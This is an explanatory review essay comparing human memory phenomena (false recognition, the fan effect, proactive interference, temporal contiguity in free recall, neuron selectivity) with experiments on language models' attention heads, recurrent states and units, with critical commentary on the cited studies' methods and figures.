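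An obvious explanation is that attention lets a language model check for the exact word. Afendulev and colleagues tested this with their hybrid models. The intact models accepted no lures. With only the recurrent state left, six models accepted between 29% and 99% of lures, but at most 18% of unrelated words. The compressed state seems to preserve what a list was about without preserving exactly which words were in it. With only the attention cache left, three of the models rejected nearly every lure, as the explanation predicts, but the other three accepted 29–60%. One of these also accepted 56% of unrelated words, so it was generally inclined to answer yes.

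The same researchers also tested words built from parts of studied words. After a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight", they asked whether "sunlight" had been on it. Using only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of such words. When the list contained only one of the two parts, it accepted 18% or 5%, depending on which part. People make a similar error when they remember the parts of two things and combine them wrongly. GPT-4.1 made a similar error with whole facts.

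### The fan effect

In 1974 the psychologist John Anderson found that people take longer to recognise a fact about a person or place if they have learned other facts about that person or place. An item's fan is the number of facts learned about it. If someone learns only that the lawyer is in the library, "lawyer" has a fan of 1. If they also learn that the lawyer is in the park, its fan is 2, and they take longer to confirm either fact.

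The fan effect was important in the development of ACT-R, a mathematical theory of cognition in which every memory has an activation. The activation of memory $i$ is

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}, \qquad S_{ji} = S - \ln(\text{fan}_j)$$

$B_i$ is the memory's baseline activation, which does not depend on the question. Each cue $j$ in the question, such as "lawyer" or "library", adds activation equal to its share of attention, $W_j$, times the strength of its link to the memory, $S_{ji}$. That strength is a maximum, $S$, minus the natural logarithm of the cue's fan. If two cues share attention equally, raising both fans from 1 to 2 lowers the activation by $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, and raising both from 1 to 20 lowers it by about 3.0. ACT-R therefore predicts that a high fan weakens access to the studied fact.

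Nobody can measure this activation in GPT-4.1, so Cao and colleagues used the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers. For a test question $q$, they computed

$$a(q) = \log \frac{P(\text{old} \mid q)}{P(\text{new} \mid q)}$$

where "old" means that the model judges the fact to be one it studied. A score of zero means the answers are equally likely, and a score of 3 favours "old" by about 20 to 1. ACT-R's authors also interpret activation as a kind of log-odds, the odds that a memory will be needed, but Cao and colleagues do not assume that the two quantities are the same.

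In the first experiment, the model's accuracy fell from 0.991 on lists of 32 facts with a fan of 1 to 0.915 on lists with a fan of 2. The second experiment tested seven fan levels from 1 to 20, using invented objects and locations so that the model could not rely on earlier associations. The researchers did five runs with new materials, each with 980 studied pairs and 980 foils.

Accuracy alone would not show what went wrong, because a model can lose accuracy by rejecting studied pairs or by accepting foils. Signal detection theory separates the two. A hit is an "old" answer to a studied item, and a false alarm is an "old" answer to an unstudied one. A participant who called everything old would score 100% hits and remember nothing. The usual measure of how well someone tells the two apart is

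$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $H$ and $F$ are the hit and false-alarm rates. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.975 becomes about 1.96. At fan 1, GPT-4.1's hit rate of 0.970 converts to 1.88 and its false-alarm rate of 0.169 to −0.96, which gives a $d'$ of 2.84. At fan 20 the values are 2.26 and 0.06, for a $d'$ of about 2.19.

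| GPT-4.1's answers | Fan 1 | Fan 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.970 | 0.988 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.169 | 0.525 |
| Average log-odds for studied pairs | about 6.6 | about 8.3 |
| Average log-odds for foils | about −4.7 | about 0 |
| $d'$ | 2.84 | 2.19 |

The model's hit rate and log-odds for studied pairs both rose with fan, whereas they should have fallen if a high fan had made the model lose those pairs. Nearly all the extra errors came from foils, which the model confidently rejected at fan 1 and accepted about half the time at fan 20. The model recognized the object and the location in a foil, and increasingly treated that as evidence that it had seen them together.

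Global-matching theories of memory predict this, because they hold that people judge how familiar something is by adding up its similarity to everything they studied. A foil's parts match more studied facts as the fan rises, so the foil becomes more familiar. Cao and colleagues conclude that their data favour this account over ACT-R's, in which links weaken, although they have not yet fitted either theory to the model's individual answers. Part of the change may be a general drift towards answering "old", because the average log-odds rose for studied pairs as well as foils. The $d'$ values did not fall steadily from one fan level to the next.

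The design also seems to run out of unstudied pairs to use as foils at the highest fan levels. Cao and colleagues describe 20 objects and 20 locations at each level, which allow only 400 different pairs. At fan 20 the study list contains all 400. At fan 12 it contains 240, which leaves 160 for 240 foils. Unless the foils came from somewhere else, some must have been repeats or facts the model had studied, and for studied facts "old" was the right answer. False alarms began to rise at fan 3, where there are plenty of unused pairs, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size at fan 20.

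GPT-4.1's results match those of a 1983 study of people by Lynne Reder and Brian Ross, in which false alarms rose from 9% at fan 1 to 22% at fan 4, with no consistent fall in hits. A 1977 experiment by Wayne Wickelgren and Albert Corbett found a different pattern in people. Raising the fan from 1 to 2 increased false alarms from 3% to 7%, but it also lowered hits from 98% to 90%.

An earlier experiment also found the effect on unstudied items. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, gave models a list containing half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether another bird was present or absent. They used typicality, or how good an example of the category people consider an item, as a stand-in for fan. When a bird was missing from the list, Mistral and SOLAR showed more uncertainty about its absence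 if it was a typical bird, such as a robin. They showed no such pattern when the bird was in the list. Roberts and colleagues suggest that finding a word confirms its presence, but failing to find it always leaves open the possibility that it was overlooked. Four other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3, showed no significant effect in either case.

### Old values and new values

Interference is a failure to recall one memory because similar memories compete with it. In proactive interference, earlier learning disrupts memory for something newer. For example, a person who moves house may give the old address by mistake. After a few years, the same person may struggle to remember the old address because of the new one, which is called retroactive interference. In the standard experiment, participants learn one answer to a cue and later a different answer to the same cue, then try to recall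 one of the two.

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tests language models for proactive interference. The model reads a stream of updates, such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger", covering 46 categories in mixed order. Each category receives between 3 and 400 values, and the model has to give the latest value for every category. The task resembles finding a patient's current blood pressure in a hospital log that also contains all the earlier readings.

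Accuracy fell roughly log-linearly, by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the number of updates. At 400 updates, most mid-sized models scored close to zero, while the largest models did much better. At low and moderate loads, most wrong answers were earlier values of the right category. As the load increased, the models gave wrong values from further back in the stream and more values that had never appeared in it.

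More updates also make the input longer, which might be what causes the decline. Wang and Sun checked this by keeping the stream the same length and asking for fewer categories. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to track two categories, but less than 5% right with 46. Length alone cannot explain that difference, but this control doesn't isolate the effect of competing old values either, because it changes how much the model has to report while the number of old values per category stays the same.

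People can deliberately set aside outdated information, so Wang and Sun inserted instructions to forget all previous updates to a category. These instructions improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points at 100 updates, and the errors clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. It worked better to insert a fake exchange in which a user asked for the current values, an assistant answered, and the user announced a new task. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. Asking models to reason step by step generally did not help.

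Wang and Sun contrast the models' steady decline with human performance, which levels off after a certain amount of interference. They took the human result from earlier studies and did not test people on the same streams. Their tests ended in May 2025, so the percentages describe models that newer ones have since replaced.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used nearly the same task to compare the two kinds of interference. They tested 39 models on streams with 3 to 300 values per category and asked for either the first value or the latest. The input was identical in both conditions, so only the direction of the interference differed. Average accuracy for the first value stayed above 90% up to 50 values and dropped to 25% at 300. Accuracy for the latest value fell from 94% to 3%.

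To summarise each model's results in one number, they calculated the area under its accuracy curve, using a logarithmic scale for the number of values $N$:

$$\text{score} = \int_{N=3}^{300} \text{accuracy}(N)\; d\big(\log_{10}(N+1)\big)$$

Accuracy is in percent, so a model with no errors would score about 188. All 39 models scored higher for first values than for latest ones, by an average of 69.5 points, so old values disrupted memory for new ones more than the reverse. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, though the result depends on the details of the task.

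The two scores correlated at only 0.21 across the models. The number of parameters accounted for 49% of the variation in the first-value score but 6% of the variation in the latest-value score. Chattaraj and Raj conclude that separate mechanisms preserve early information and select recent information.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. With 39 models, the correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.11 to 0.49. Most models also recalled first values almost perfectly over much of the range, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Many of the model sizes are estimates because developers do not disclose them. Wang and Sun had found that larger open models resisted proactive interference better.

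The two kinds of error also divide less clearly between the conditions than the researchers suggest. When models got the first value wrong, they gave no value in 51% of cases and another value from the same category in 46%. When they got the latest value wrong, the figures were 42.5% and 56%. Chattaraj and Raj acknowledge that behaviour alone cannot rule out a single mechanism with two bottlenecks.

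Several results for individual models also look wrong. Llama-3.2-3b reportedly got 0% right with 3 values per category but 76% with 300. GPT-5 has a first-value score of 186.4, but its accuracy at 300 values was 38%, which would limit its score to about 182 if accuracy changed linearly between the last two test points. Five models from three companies have a score of exactly 162.5. A few such errors would not erase the large overall gap between first and latest values, but they could change how individual models rank.

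One possible cause of proactive interference is the way attention shares out its weights. Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, argues that outdated entries in the cache drown out the current one by sheer number, and proposes a mechanism for removing them, so far tested only on a tiny model. Imagine a single attention head looking for the latest value of a category. If its query matches the latest entry well enough to give it 20 times the weight of each older entry, the latest entry's share is

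$$\frac{20}{20 + (N - 1)}$$

The share is 91% with 3 values and 6% with 300. An induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of what followed it, would have the same problem when a category name has occurred 300 times. This arithmetic explains why competition increases with the number of updates, but if nothing else mattered, the first value would be just as hard to find as the last.

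Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the first value has an advantage because every later token can attend to it, and they call the resulting bias inherent in transformer attention. Their results for Claude Opus 4.5 count against that view. It scored 178.4 for first values and 170.3 for latest ones, whereas OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 and 22.0. If those scores are correct, some developers have already removed almost all of the bias from a model through training, or their training never produced it.

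## A model of human recall compared with attention heads

The memory tests described so far compare a theory's predictions with a language model's answers, so they can't identify which parts of the model produce those answers. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) takes a mathematical theory of how people recall lists of words, the context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), and matches its parts one by one to induction heads inside transformers. Episodic memory is memory for particular events, such as having seen the word "table" on a list this morning.

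### The order in which people recall words

In free recall, people may name the words in any order, but their answers still reflect the order of the list. Someone who has just recalled the tenth word will probably recall a word near it on the list next, a tendency psychologists call temporal contiguity. They are also more likely to recall the eleventh word next than the ninth, a tendency called forward asymmetry.

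Psychologists measure both with the conditional response probability (CRP) curve. The distance between two successively recalled words in the original list is the lag, so going from the fifth word to the ninth is a lag of +4, and going from the ninth to the second is a lag of −7. For each lag,

$$\text{CRP}(\text{lag}) = \frac{\text{number of times participants made that move}}{\text{number of times they could have made it}}$$

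The denominator matters because some moves are impossible. As Healey (2018) explains, a person who has just recalled the last word can't move forward, and researchers also leave out moves to words the person has already recalled. The human curve usually peaks at +1 and −1, with +1 higher, and falls steeply as moves get longer in either direction.

One explanation for contiguity is that people link neighbouring words while holding them together in short-term memory. But *A Distributed Representation of Temporal Context* (Howard and Kahana, 2001) points out that contiguity survives when people do 16 seconds of demanding arithmetic between one word and the next, which should clear short-term memory. In an experiment in *The Persistence of Memory* (Howard, 2008), participants studied and recalled 48 lists and then took a surprise test on all of them. Contiguity extended even to words from different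 lists, studied several hundred seconds apart.

### How CMR explains the pattern

Howard and Kahana proposed that people maintain a "temporal context", a slowly changing mixture of their recent experiences. When people study a list of words, each word becomes linked to the context in which it appeared. Recalling a word brings back some of that context, which helps cue other words from the same part of the list. Polyn, Norman and Kahana (2009) generalised this theory into CMR in *A context maintenance and retrieval model of organizational processes in free recall*.

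In the simplest version of CMR, each word is a vector $\mathbf{f}$ with a 1 in its own slot and zeros elsewhere. When word $i$ appears, the context $\mathbf{t}$ changes to

$$\mathbf{t}_i = \rho\,\mathbf{t}_{i-1} + \beta\,\mathbf{f}_i, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls how much each new word changes the context, and $\rho$ shrinks the old contents so that the vector keeps a length of 1. If $\beta$ is 0.7, $\rho$ is about 0.71. After the words "light, cat, table, water", the context contains "water" with a weight of 0.70, "table" with 0.50, "cat" with 0.36 and "light" with 0.25.

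CMR stores what it learns in two association matrices. One leads from words to contexts and the other from contexts to words:

$$\mathbf{M}^{\mathrm{FT}} = \sum_i \mathbf{t}_{i-1}\mathbf{f}_i^{\top}, \qquad \mathbf{M}^{\mathrm{TF}} = \sum_i \mathbf{f}_i\mathbf{t}_{i-1}^{\top}$$

Both link each word to the context just before it. When a person recalls word $j$, the first matrix returns its old context, $\mathbf{t}_{j-1}$. The word also brings a context it had before the experiment, which in this simple version is just $\mathbf{f}_j$. CMR mixes the two in proportions set by a parameter $\gamma$:

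$$\mathbf{t}^{\mathrm{IN}} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{f}_j + \gamma\,\mathbf{t}_{j-1}$$

It then adds this mixture to the current context and uses the second matrix to compare the result with the context stored for every word. The closer the match, the more support a word receives.

Suppose the list is "light, cat, table, water, stone" and a person has just recalled "table". The table below shows how much support the other words receive when $\beta$ is 0.7, leaving out any context that remains from before that recall.

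| Candidate | Lag | Support from "table" itself ($\gamma=0$) | Support from its old context ($\gamma=1$) | Equal mixture ($\gamma=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | −2 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| cat | −1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| water | +1 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| stone | +2 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The old context supports neighbours on both sides equally, because contexts from nearby moments resemble each other. This produces contiguity. "Table" itself supports only the later words, because it wasn't part of the context until after it appeared. This produces forward asymmetry. CMR converts the support into recall probabilities, for example with the same exponential function that attention heads use to compute their weights.

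The parameters can change this behaviour a great deal. For example, if $\beta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0, the context contains only the latest word, each word cues only its successor, and CMR recalls the list in order.

Lohnas and Healey (2021), in *The role of context in episodic memory*, favour the family of theories that includes CMR but list several others that can produce contiguity. In positional coding theories, for example, people link each word to a representation of its position or time and confuse neighbouring positions. This alternative is relevant to transformers because they can also represent token positions.

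### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains the random words "light cat table water" and later "light cat" again. To raise the probability of "table", an induction head has to attend to the earlier "table" because it followed "cat", but the token "table" doesn't initially carry information about the word before it. Researchers studying small two-layer transformers have found two ways for an earlier head to supply that information.

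In the first, the earlier head attends from each token to the one before it and writes that previous token's identity into the current token's running vector. The vector for "table" then includes the fact that "cat" preceded it. When "cat" appears again, the induction head's query for "cat" matches this information in the key for "table", and the head copies "table". Researchers call this K-composition because the earlier head's output goes into the key.

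In the second, Q-composition, the earlier head attends from the second "cat" to the first and retrieves its position, 2. The induction head uses this output to form a query for position 3 and copies the token there, so the prediction is again "table".

### Matching the parts

Ji-An and colleagues argue that CMR works much like Q-composition, because in CMR a word retrieves its old context, and that context then retrieves a word. They match the parts of the two mechanisms as follows:

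| CMR | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Word vector $\mathbf{f}_i$ | The token's initial vector |
| Context just before the word, $\mathbf{t}_{i-1}$ | The vector that encodes the token's position |
| Word-to-context links learned from the list | The earlier head, which finds the same token and retrieves its position |
| Word-to-context links from before the experiment | A feed-forward layer |
| Updating the context | Adding to the residual stream |
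| Context-to-word links | The induction head, which retrieves the next token |
| Comparing the result with every studied word | Converting the final vector into a score for every token |

The algebra supports the match for the two matrices. Multiplying the first one by the current word $\mathbf{f}_k$ gives

$$\mathbf{M}^{\mathrm{FT}}\mathbf{f}_k = \sum_i (\mathbf{f}_i\cdot\mathbf{f}_k)\,\mathbf{t}_{i-1}$$

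The formula compares the current word with each earlier word and adds up the earlier words' contexts, weighted by how well each word matches the current one. The current word acts as a query, the earlier words as keys, and their contexts as values, so the formula is attention without the exponential function that normally sharpens the weights.

The match is looser elsewhere. CMR builds its context one word at a time from the words themselves, but a transformer can assign position vectors to all tokens at once, regardless of what the tokens are. An induction head also uses learned weights to get from position 2 to position 3, whereas CMR needs no separate step, because adding "table" to the context that preceded it gives roughly the context stored with "water".

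### Fitting CMR to attention heads

To compare CMR with trained language models, Ji-An and colleagues gave each model 100 common words in random order, then repeated the sequence. The first copy served as the study list and the second as the recall period. They measured how strongly each head's query for a word in the second copy matched the keys around that word's first occurrence, up to five places on either side. Averaging these scores over many words gave each head a curve like the human one. In GPT-2 small, the head that behaved most like an ideal induction head had higher scores near the matching word than further away, and higher scores after it than before it.

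The researchers then adjusted CMR's parameters to fit each head's curve and measured the remaining error, which they call the CMR distance. They did this for 12 models: GPT-2 small, eight sizes of Pythia, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. As a baseline, they fitted a Gaussian, or bell curve, with the same number of parameters. For the strongest induction heads, the average CMR distance was between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on how many heads they included, compared with an average Gaussian distance between 0.97 and 1.0.

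A bell curve should fit better than that. The distance formula divides the squared errors by the variance of the head's scores. If this is the variance across lags, as the formula suggests, a flat line at the average score would have a distance of 1, so the fitted bell curves were barely better than flat lines. But a narrow bell curve centred on +1 would fit a sharp peak there very well, and the fitting procedure may have missed it. CMR's small errors still mean it describes these heads closely, but the baseline gives little reason to think a simpler curve would fail to do so.

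Heads with a low CMR distance were most common in the middle and later layers. One of them, in GPT-2, peaks at lag 0, meaning that it attends to the earlier copy of a word rather than the word after it. Ji-An and colleagues regard this as evidence that CMR describes more than induction heads. It also means that a low CMR distance does not identify one particular mechanism.

Pythia's developers published copies of the models from many points in training, so the researchers could follow how the curves changed. As the models got better at predicting the repeated words, the fitted values of $\beta$ rose, especially early in training, and ended in a range similar to that of human participants. People who are better at free recall also tend to show stronger temporal clustering. Under CMR, a $\beta$ that is high but below 1 works best when memory is noisy, because a person who can't retrieve the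 next word may still reach the one after it. It is less clear why a transformer would need such a backup, because the entries in its cache do not fade.

### Ablating the CMR-like heads

Random word lists are unusual text, so Ji-An and colleagues also tested whether the CMR-like heads matter for ordinary writing. They ablated the 10% of heads with the lowest CMR distance in each model and compared the result with ablating the same number of random heads. The models then read 2,000 passages from the web. For each model, the researchers calculated

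$$\text{score} = \text{loss at token 500} - \text{loss at token 50}$$

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a token. A model that makes good use of its context should predict the 500th token better than the 50th, so a lower score is better. Researchers call this use of the context in-context learning. In most of the models, ablating CMR-like heads harmed it more than ablating random heads did, and the effect was particularly clear in GPT-2 and Qwen-7B.

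Ji-An and colleagues caution that the remaining heads may compensate for an ablation, and that even the intact Pythia models made little use of the longer context. They also acknowledge that some other property of the CMR-like heads could explain why ablating them did damage. This is a serious gap because many of these heads are induction heads, which earlier researchers had already linked to in-context learning. Comparing heads that copy equally well but differ in how closely they fit CMR would better test whether the human-like curve matters.

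### From attention to predictions

A head's attention scores are several steps away from the model's output, and the output is closer to what psychologists measure in people. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) examined both in GPT-2 models they trained from scratch. To test the output, they gave a model 500 tokens in random order, repeated the middle one, and recorded the probability of each listed token coming next. After about 1,000 training steps, the probability of the token at lag +1 had risen roughly tenfold. Ablating the induction heads, about 5% of all heads, eliminated this preference. Ablating the same number of other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect.

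Inside the models, the induction heads' scores fell off gradually after the matching token but showed no such gradient before it. The researchers summarised the decline with a time constant, the number of tokens over which the extra attention falls to about 37% of its starting value. For most heads it was between 2 and 4. That is close to CMR with a $\beta$ of 0.7, where forward support has a time constant of about 3 words. But CMR produces only forward support when, and only when, $\gamma$ is 0 and nothing remains of the earlier context, as in the "table itself" column of the worked example. In that case, recalling a word doesn't bring back its old context, although the central idea of the theory is that it does.

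Mistry and colleagues also varied the strength of the position vectors during training. Doubling the normal strength more than doubled the average induction score, which measures how much attention a head gives to the token after the match. The number of induction heads fell from 20 to 13, and the models' overall accuracy at predicting text barely changed. These results suggest that position vectors help induction heads link a token to its successor, as either kind of composition would require.

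Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, repeated the output test on larger models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, each in a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions. The prompt had 500 common English words in random order, followed by a repeat of the word at position 250, counting from zero. Some words suggest others by their meaning, as "blue" suggests "sky", so they averaged the results over 5,000 shuffled orders.

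Both versions of Qwen and Gemma, and the instruction-trained Mistral, had a clear peak at lag +1. The base Mistral instead tended to repeat the word it had just read. Llama's curve was almost flat, with a slight rise at +1. Even in the base Gemma, which had the highest peak, the next word in the list received only 7% of the probability, so the peaks are high only relative to other lags.

The next table gives the probability at lag +1 for the instruction-trained models after ablation. The middle columns are for ablating 1 and 100 induction heads, in order of induction score, and the last column is for ablating 100 random heads with low scores.

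| Model | 1 induction head ablated | 100 induction heads ablated | 100 random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 4.30% | 1.42% | 6.87% |
| Qwen | 0.42% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Gemma | 0.35% | 0.16% | 1.44% |
| Llama | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.17% |

Ablating random heads often raised the peak, perhaps because some of those heads normally counteract the induction heads. In the base Gemma, however, ablating 100 random heads lowered the probability at +1 from 7.1% to 0.5%, almost as much as ablating 100 induction heads, which lowered it to 0.2%. The difference was clearer with 50 heads ablated, when the probability was 3.7% without random heads and 0.3% without induction heads. Some of the figures for random heads look wrong. For the instruction-trained Gemma, the reported probabilities after ablating 100, 200 and 250 random heads are identical to five decimal places, which would be surprising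 if the larger ablations removed more heads.

Bajaj and colleagues then gave the models a task with a correct order. Each prompt contained study lists of 14 letters, followed by exact copies, and the model had to produce the copy of the tenth list. Only Llama and Qwen learned the task reliably. The instruction-trained Llama moved from one letter to the next correctly with a probability of 0.98. This fell to 0.28 when 50 induction heads were ablated, but only to 0.90 when 50 random heads were ablated. For Qwen, the corresponding figures were 0.97, 0.00 and 1.00. With 100 heads ablated, however, Qwen did no better after random ablation than after induction-head ablation, so ablating that many heads gives only weak evidence about any particular type of head.

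The copying task also shows that Llama's flat curve, measured with a single repeated word, underestimated its ability. Llama can follow the order of a list almost perfectly when examples make the task clear.

### Where the human parallel weakens

After people recall "table", they are more likely to recall words on both sides of it. Most of the models in the output tests favoured only the next word, and Llama hardly favoured any word. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that this pattern is specific to transformers rather than a reproduction of human memory.

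Part of the difference could come from the task. The models were trained to predict what comes next, with no instruction that words could be recalled in any order. In serial recall, where people must recall a list in order, going backwards is a mistake. *A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall* (Lohnas, 2024) extends CMR to this task, mainly by reducing the influence of backward links and links based on meaning, and by starting recall at the first word. A transformer that favours the next word could therefore still resemble a person doing serial recall. But if CMR can fit both a broad curve and a single peak, the shape of a curve alone is weak evidence that a head works like CMR.

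*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea of retrieved context more directly. Two Llama 3.1 models read a whole Agatha Christie novel and judged which of two 50-word passages came first. The models did better when the passages were further apart, as did 97 people who had recently read the book. The models' accuracy hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, so they were not relying mainly on the plot. The researchers traced the judgement to one attention head that retrieves a signal for when a passage occurred. This resembles the first step in CMR, where an item brings back its old context. But the signal varies along a single dimension and tracks position in the text, so it fits a positional coding theory at least as well.

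### What CMR added to the study of induction heads

Engineers had scored induction heads only by their attention to the token after the match. The CRP curve showed that the surrounding tokens matter too, and that some heads outside the usual definition have similar curves. Researchers could use CMR's parameters to track these curves during training, and the model also suggests why attention to nearby tokens might be useful.

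The fits did not establish that any head in a trained language model uses CMR's procedure, and Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that this remains unclear for larger transformers. Their mapping depends on Q-composition, but a head that uses K-composition can produce the same peak at +1. Activation patching could help distinguish the two mechanisms. In the "light cat table water" example, a researcher could replace the position retrieved at the second "cat" with the position of "table". If the head uses Q-composition, its attention should move from "table" to "water". If it uses K-composition, its attention should stay on "table", because the head attends to the token immediately after the earlier "cat".

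## Single neurons, populations and learned features

Researchers who compare attention heads with CMR assume the head is the right part of a transformer to describe. Other researchers study single neurons, patterns of activity across many neurons, or features that a second network extracts from those patterns. Neuroscientists have disagreed about the same choice since the 1960s, and He and colleagues count it among the problems the two fields share.

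### Measuring what a neuron responds to

To measure a neuron's tuning, an experimenter presents many stimuli, records the response to each and averages the responses within each category. A selectivity index reduces these averages to one number. A common version is

$$SI = \frac{r_{\text{pref}} - r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{pref}} + r_{\text{other}}}$$

where $r_{\text{pref}}$ is the average response to the category that drives the neuron most strongly and $r_{\text{other}}$ is the average response to all the other categories. Suppose a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex fires 30 times a second for faces, 12 for houses, 10 for fruit and 8 for tools. The average for the other categories is 10, so the index is 20/40, or 0.5. A neuron with no preference would score 0, and one that fired only for faces would score 1.

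A neuron that fires three times a second for faces and once for everything else also scores 0.5, so the index doesn't measure how strong the response is. The formula also assumes that responses can't be negative, which is true of firing rates but not of activations in many current language models. A bigger problem is that the result depends on which stimuli the experimenter chose and how they sorted them. The "face" neuron might respond to any round object with two dark spots, and an experimenter who showed no such objects would miss this.

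### From grandmother cells to populations

In 1969 the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT a story about a surgeon who removes the brain cells that represent a patient's mother, then studies "grandmother cells". Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces how this joke became a scientific term. At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed a serious version of the idea, "gnostic units" that would respond to complex objects. Other researchers soon connected these units with recordings of cells that responded to faces. In 1972 Horace Barlow published what became known as the neuron doctrine. He attributed perception to a rather small number of active neurons in a very large, mostly silent population, in a passage quoted in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*.

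Recordings from people with epilepsy, who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, later seemed to support the idea. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* describes a neuron that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. But it did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt, and it did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The researchers could test only a few pictures on a few cells, so it is very unlikely that they found the brain's only Aniston neuron. There were probably many others, each of which would have responded to other things that nobody showed the patient.

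Barwich points out that nobody ever disproved the idea of the grandmother cell. Neuroscientists mostly stopped using it, partly because it was vague. They had not settled whether such a cell would represent one grandmother or grandmothers in general, or whether her voice or the smell of her house should also activate it. Marr complained that physiologists were measuring cell after cell without a theory of what the cells were computing.

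The main alternative was population coding, in which many neurons carry information jointly. Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues gave a famous example in 1986. A cell in a monkey's motor cortex fires most when the arm moves in one direction, and less the further the movement is from that direction. A medium firing rate is ambiguous because the arm could be moving to either side of this preferred direction. If a researcher draws an arrow in each cell's preferred direction, makes its length proportional to the firing rate and adds up all the arrows, the sum points close to the direction of the movement.

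In the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and flexible behaviour, many neurons respond to combinations of things, a property called mixed selectivity. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings from monkeys that were remembering sequences of objects. They found that they could decode each aspect of the task from the population even after eliminating every single cell's selectivity for that aspect. The firing rates of two imaginary neurons illustrate how this is possible:

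| Stimulus | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 20 | 20 |
| Green square | 20 | 0 |
| Blue diamond | 0 | 0 |
| Green diamond | 0 | 20 |

Both neurons fire 10 times a second on average for blue shapes and 10 for green ones, so each has a selectivity index of 0 for colour. Yet their responses together identify the colour, because the shape is blue if both neurons fire or neither does, and green if only one fires. An experimenter who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that neither had anything to do with colour.

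Mixing is also useful to the brain. Suppose a later neuron must respond only to blue squares and green diamonds, and can only compare a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. No weights will work if its inputs are one neuron for colour and one for shape, but adding Neuron 2 makes the task easy. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* notes that this advantage requires non-linear mixing, where a neuron's response to a combination is more than the sum of its responses to the parts. The amount of mixing may change with learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, two macaques learned to predict a reward from a combination of colour and shape, and their prefrontal activity came to vary along fewer independent dimensions.

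### Selective units in image networks

Trained networks have mixed units too. In a small recurrent network that had learned to switch between judging colour and judging motion, *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* classified about 21.6% of the units as responding to both the task rule and the stimulus. Early researchers studying image classifiers focused on more selective units, such as detectors for particular objects, and assumed these were the important ones.

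Ari Morcos and colleagues tested this assumption in 2018. They calculated a selectivity index for each unit by comparing its response to its preferred class of image with its average response to the other classes, then ablated units and measured the damage to performance. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted its importance to the task. Some units that responded to everything were as important as units that seemed to recognise cats.

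David Bau and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2020. They identified units in a scene classifier that responded to things like snow and treetops. Ablating the few units that mattered most for ski resorts made the network much worse at recognising ski resorts but hardly changed its overall accuracy. They also found units for trees in a network that generates pictures, and ablating those units removed trees from the pictures.

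The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different kinds of damage. If a network sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common classes and one unit is essential for only one of them, ablating it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A unit can therefore have a clear function and still barely affect overall accuracy. Even so, Morcos's result means that a high selectivity index alone is not evidence that a unit matters.

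### Superposition

Some units were hard to interpret. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues developed in 2022. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a direction across several neurons and the directions are allowed to overlap.

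Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts, including "dog", "apple" and "heart". The activations of the two neurons are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and the concepts are five arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. A later part of the network detects a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's arrow. When only "dog" is present, the dot products are 1 for "dog", $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ for the two neighbouring concepts and $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$ for the other two. A threshold just above 0.31 removes the false signals.

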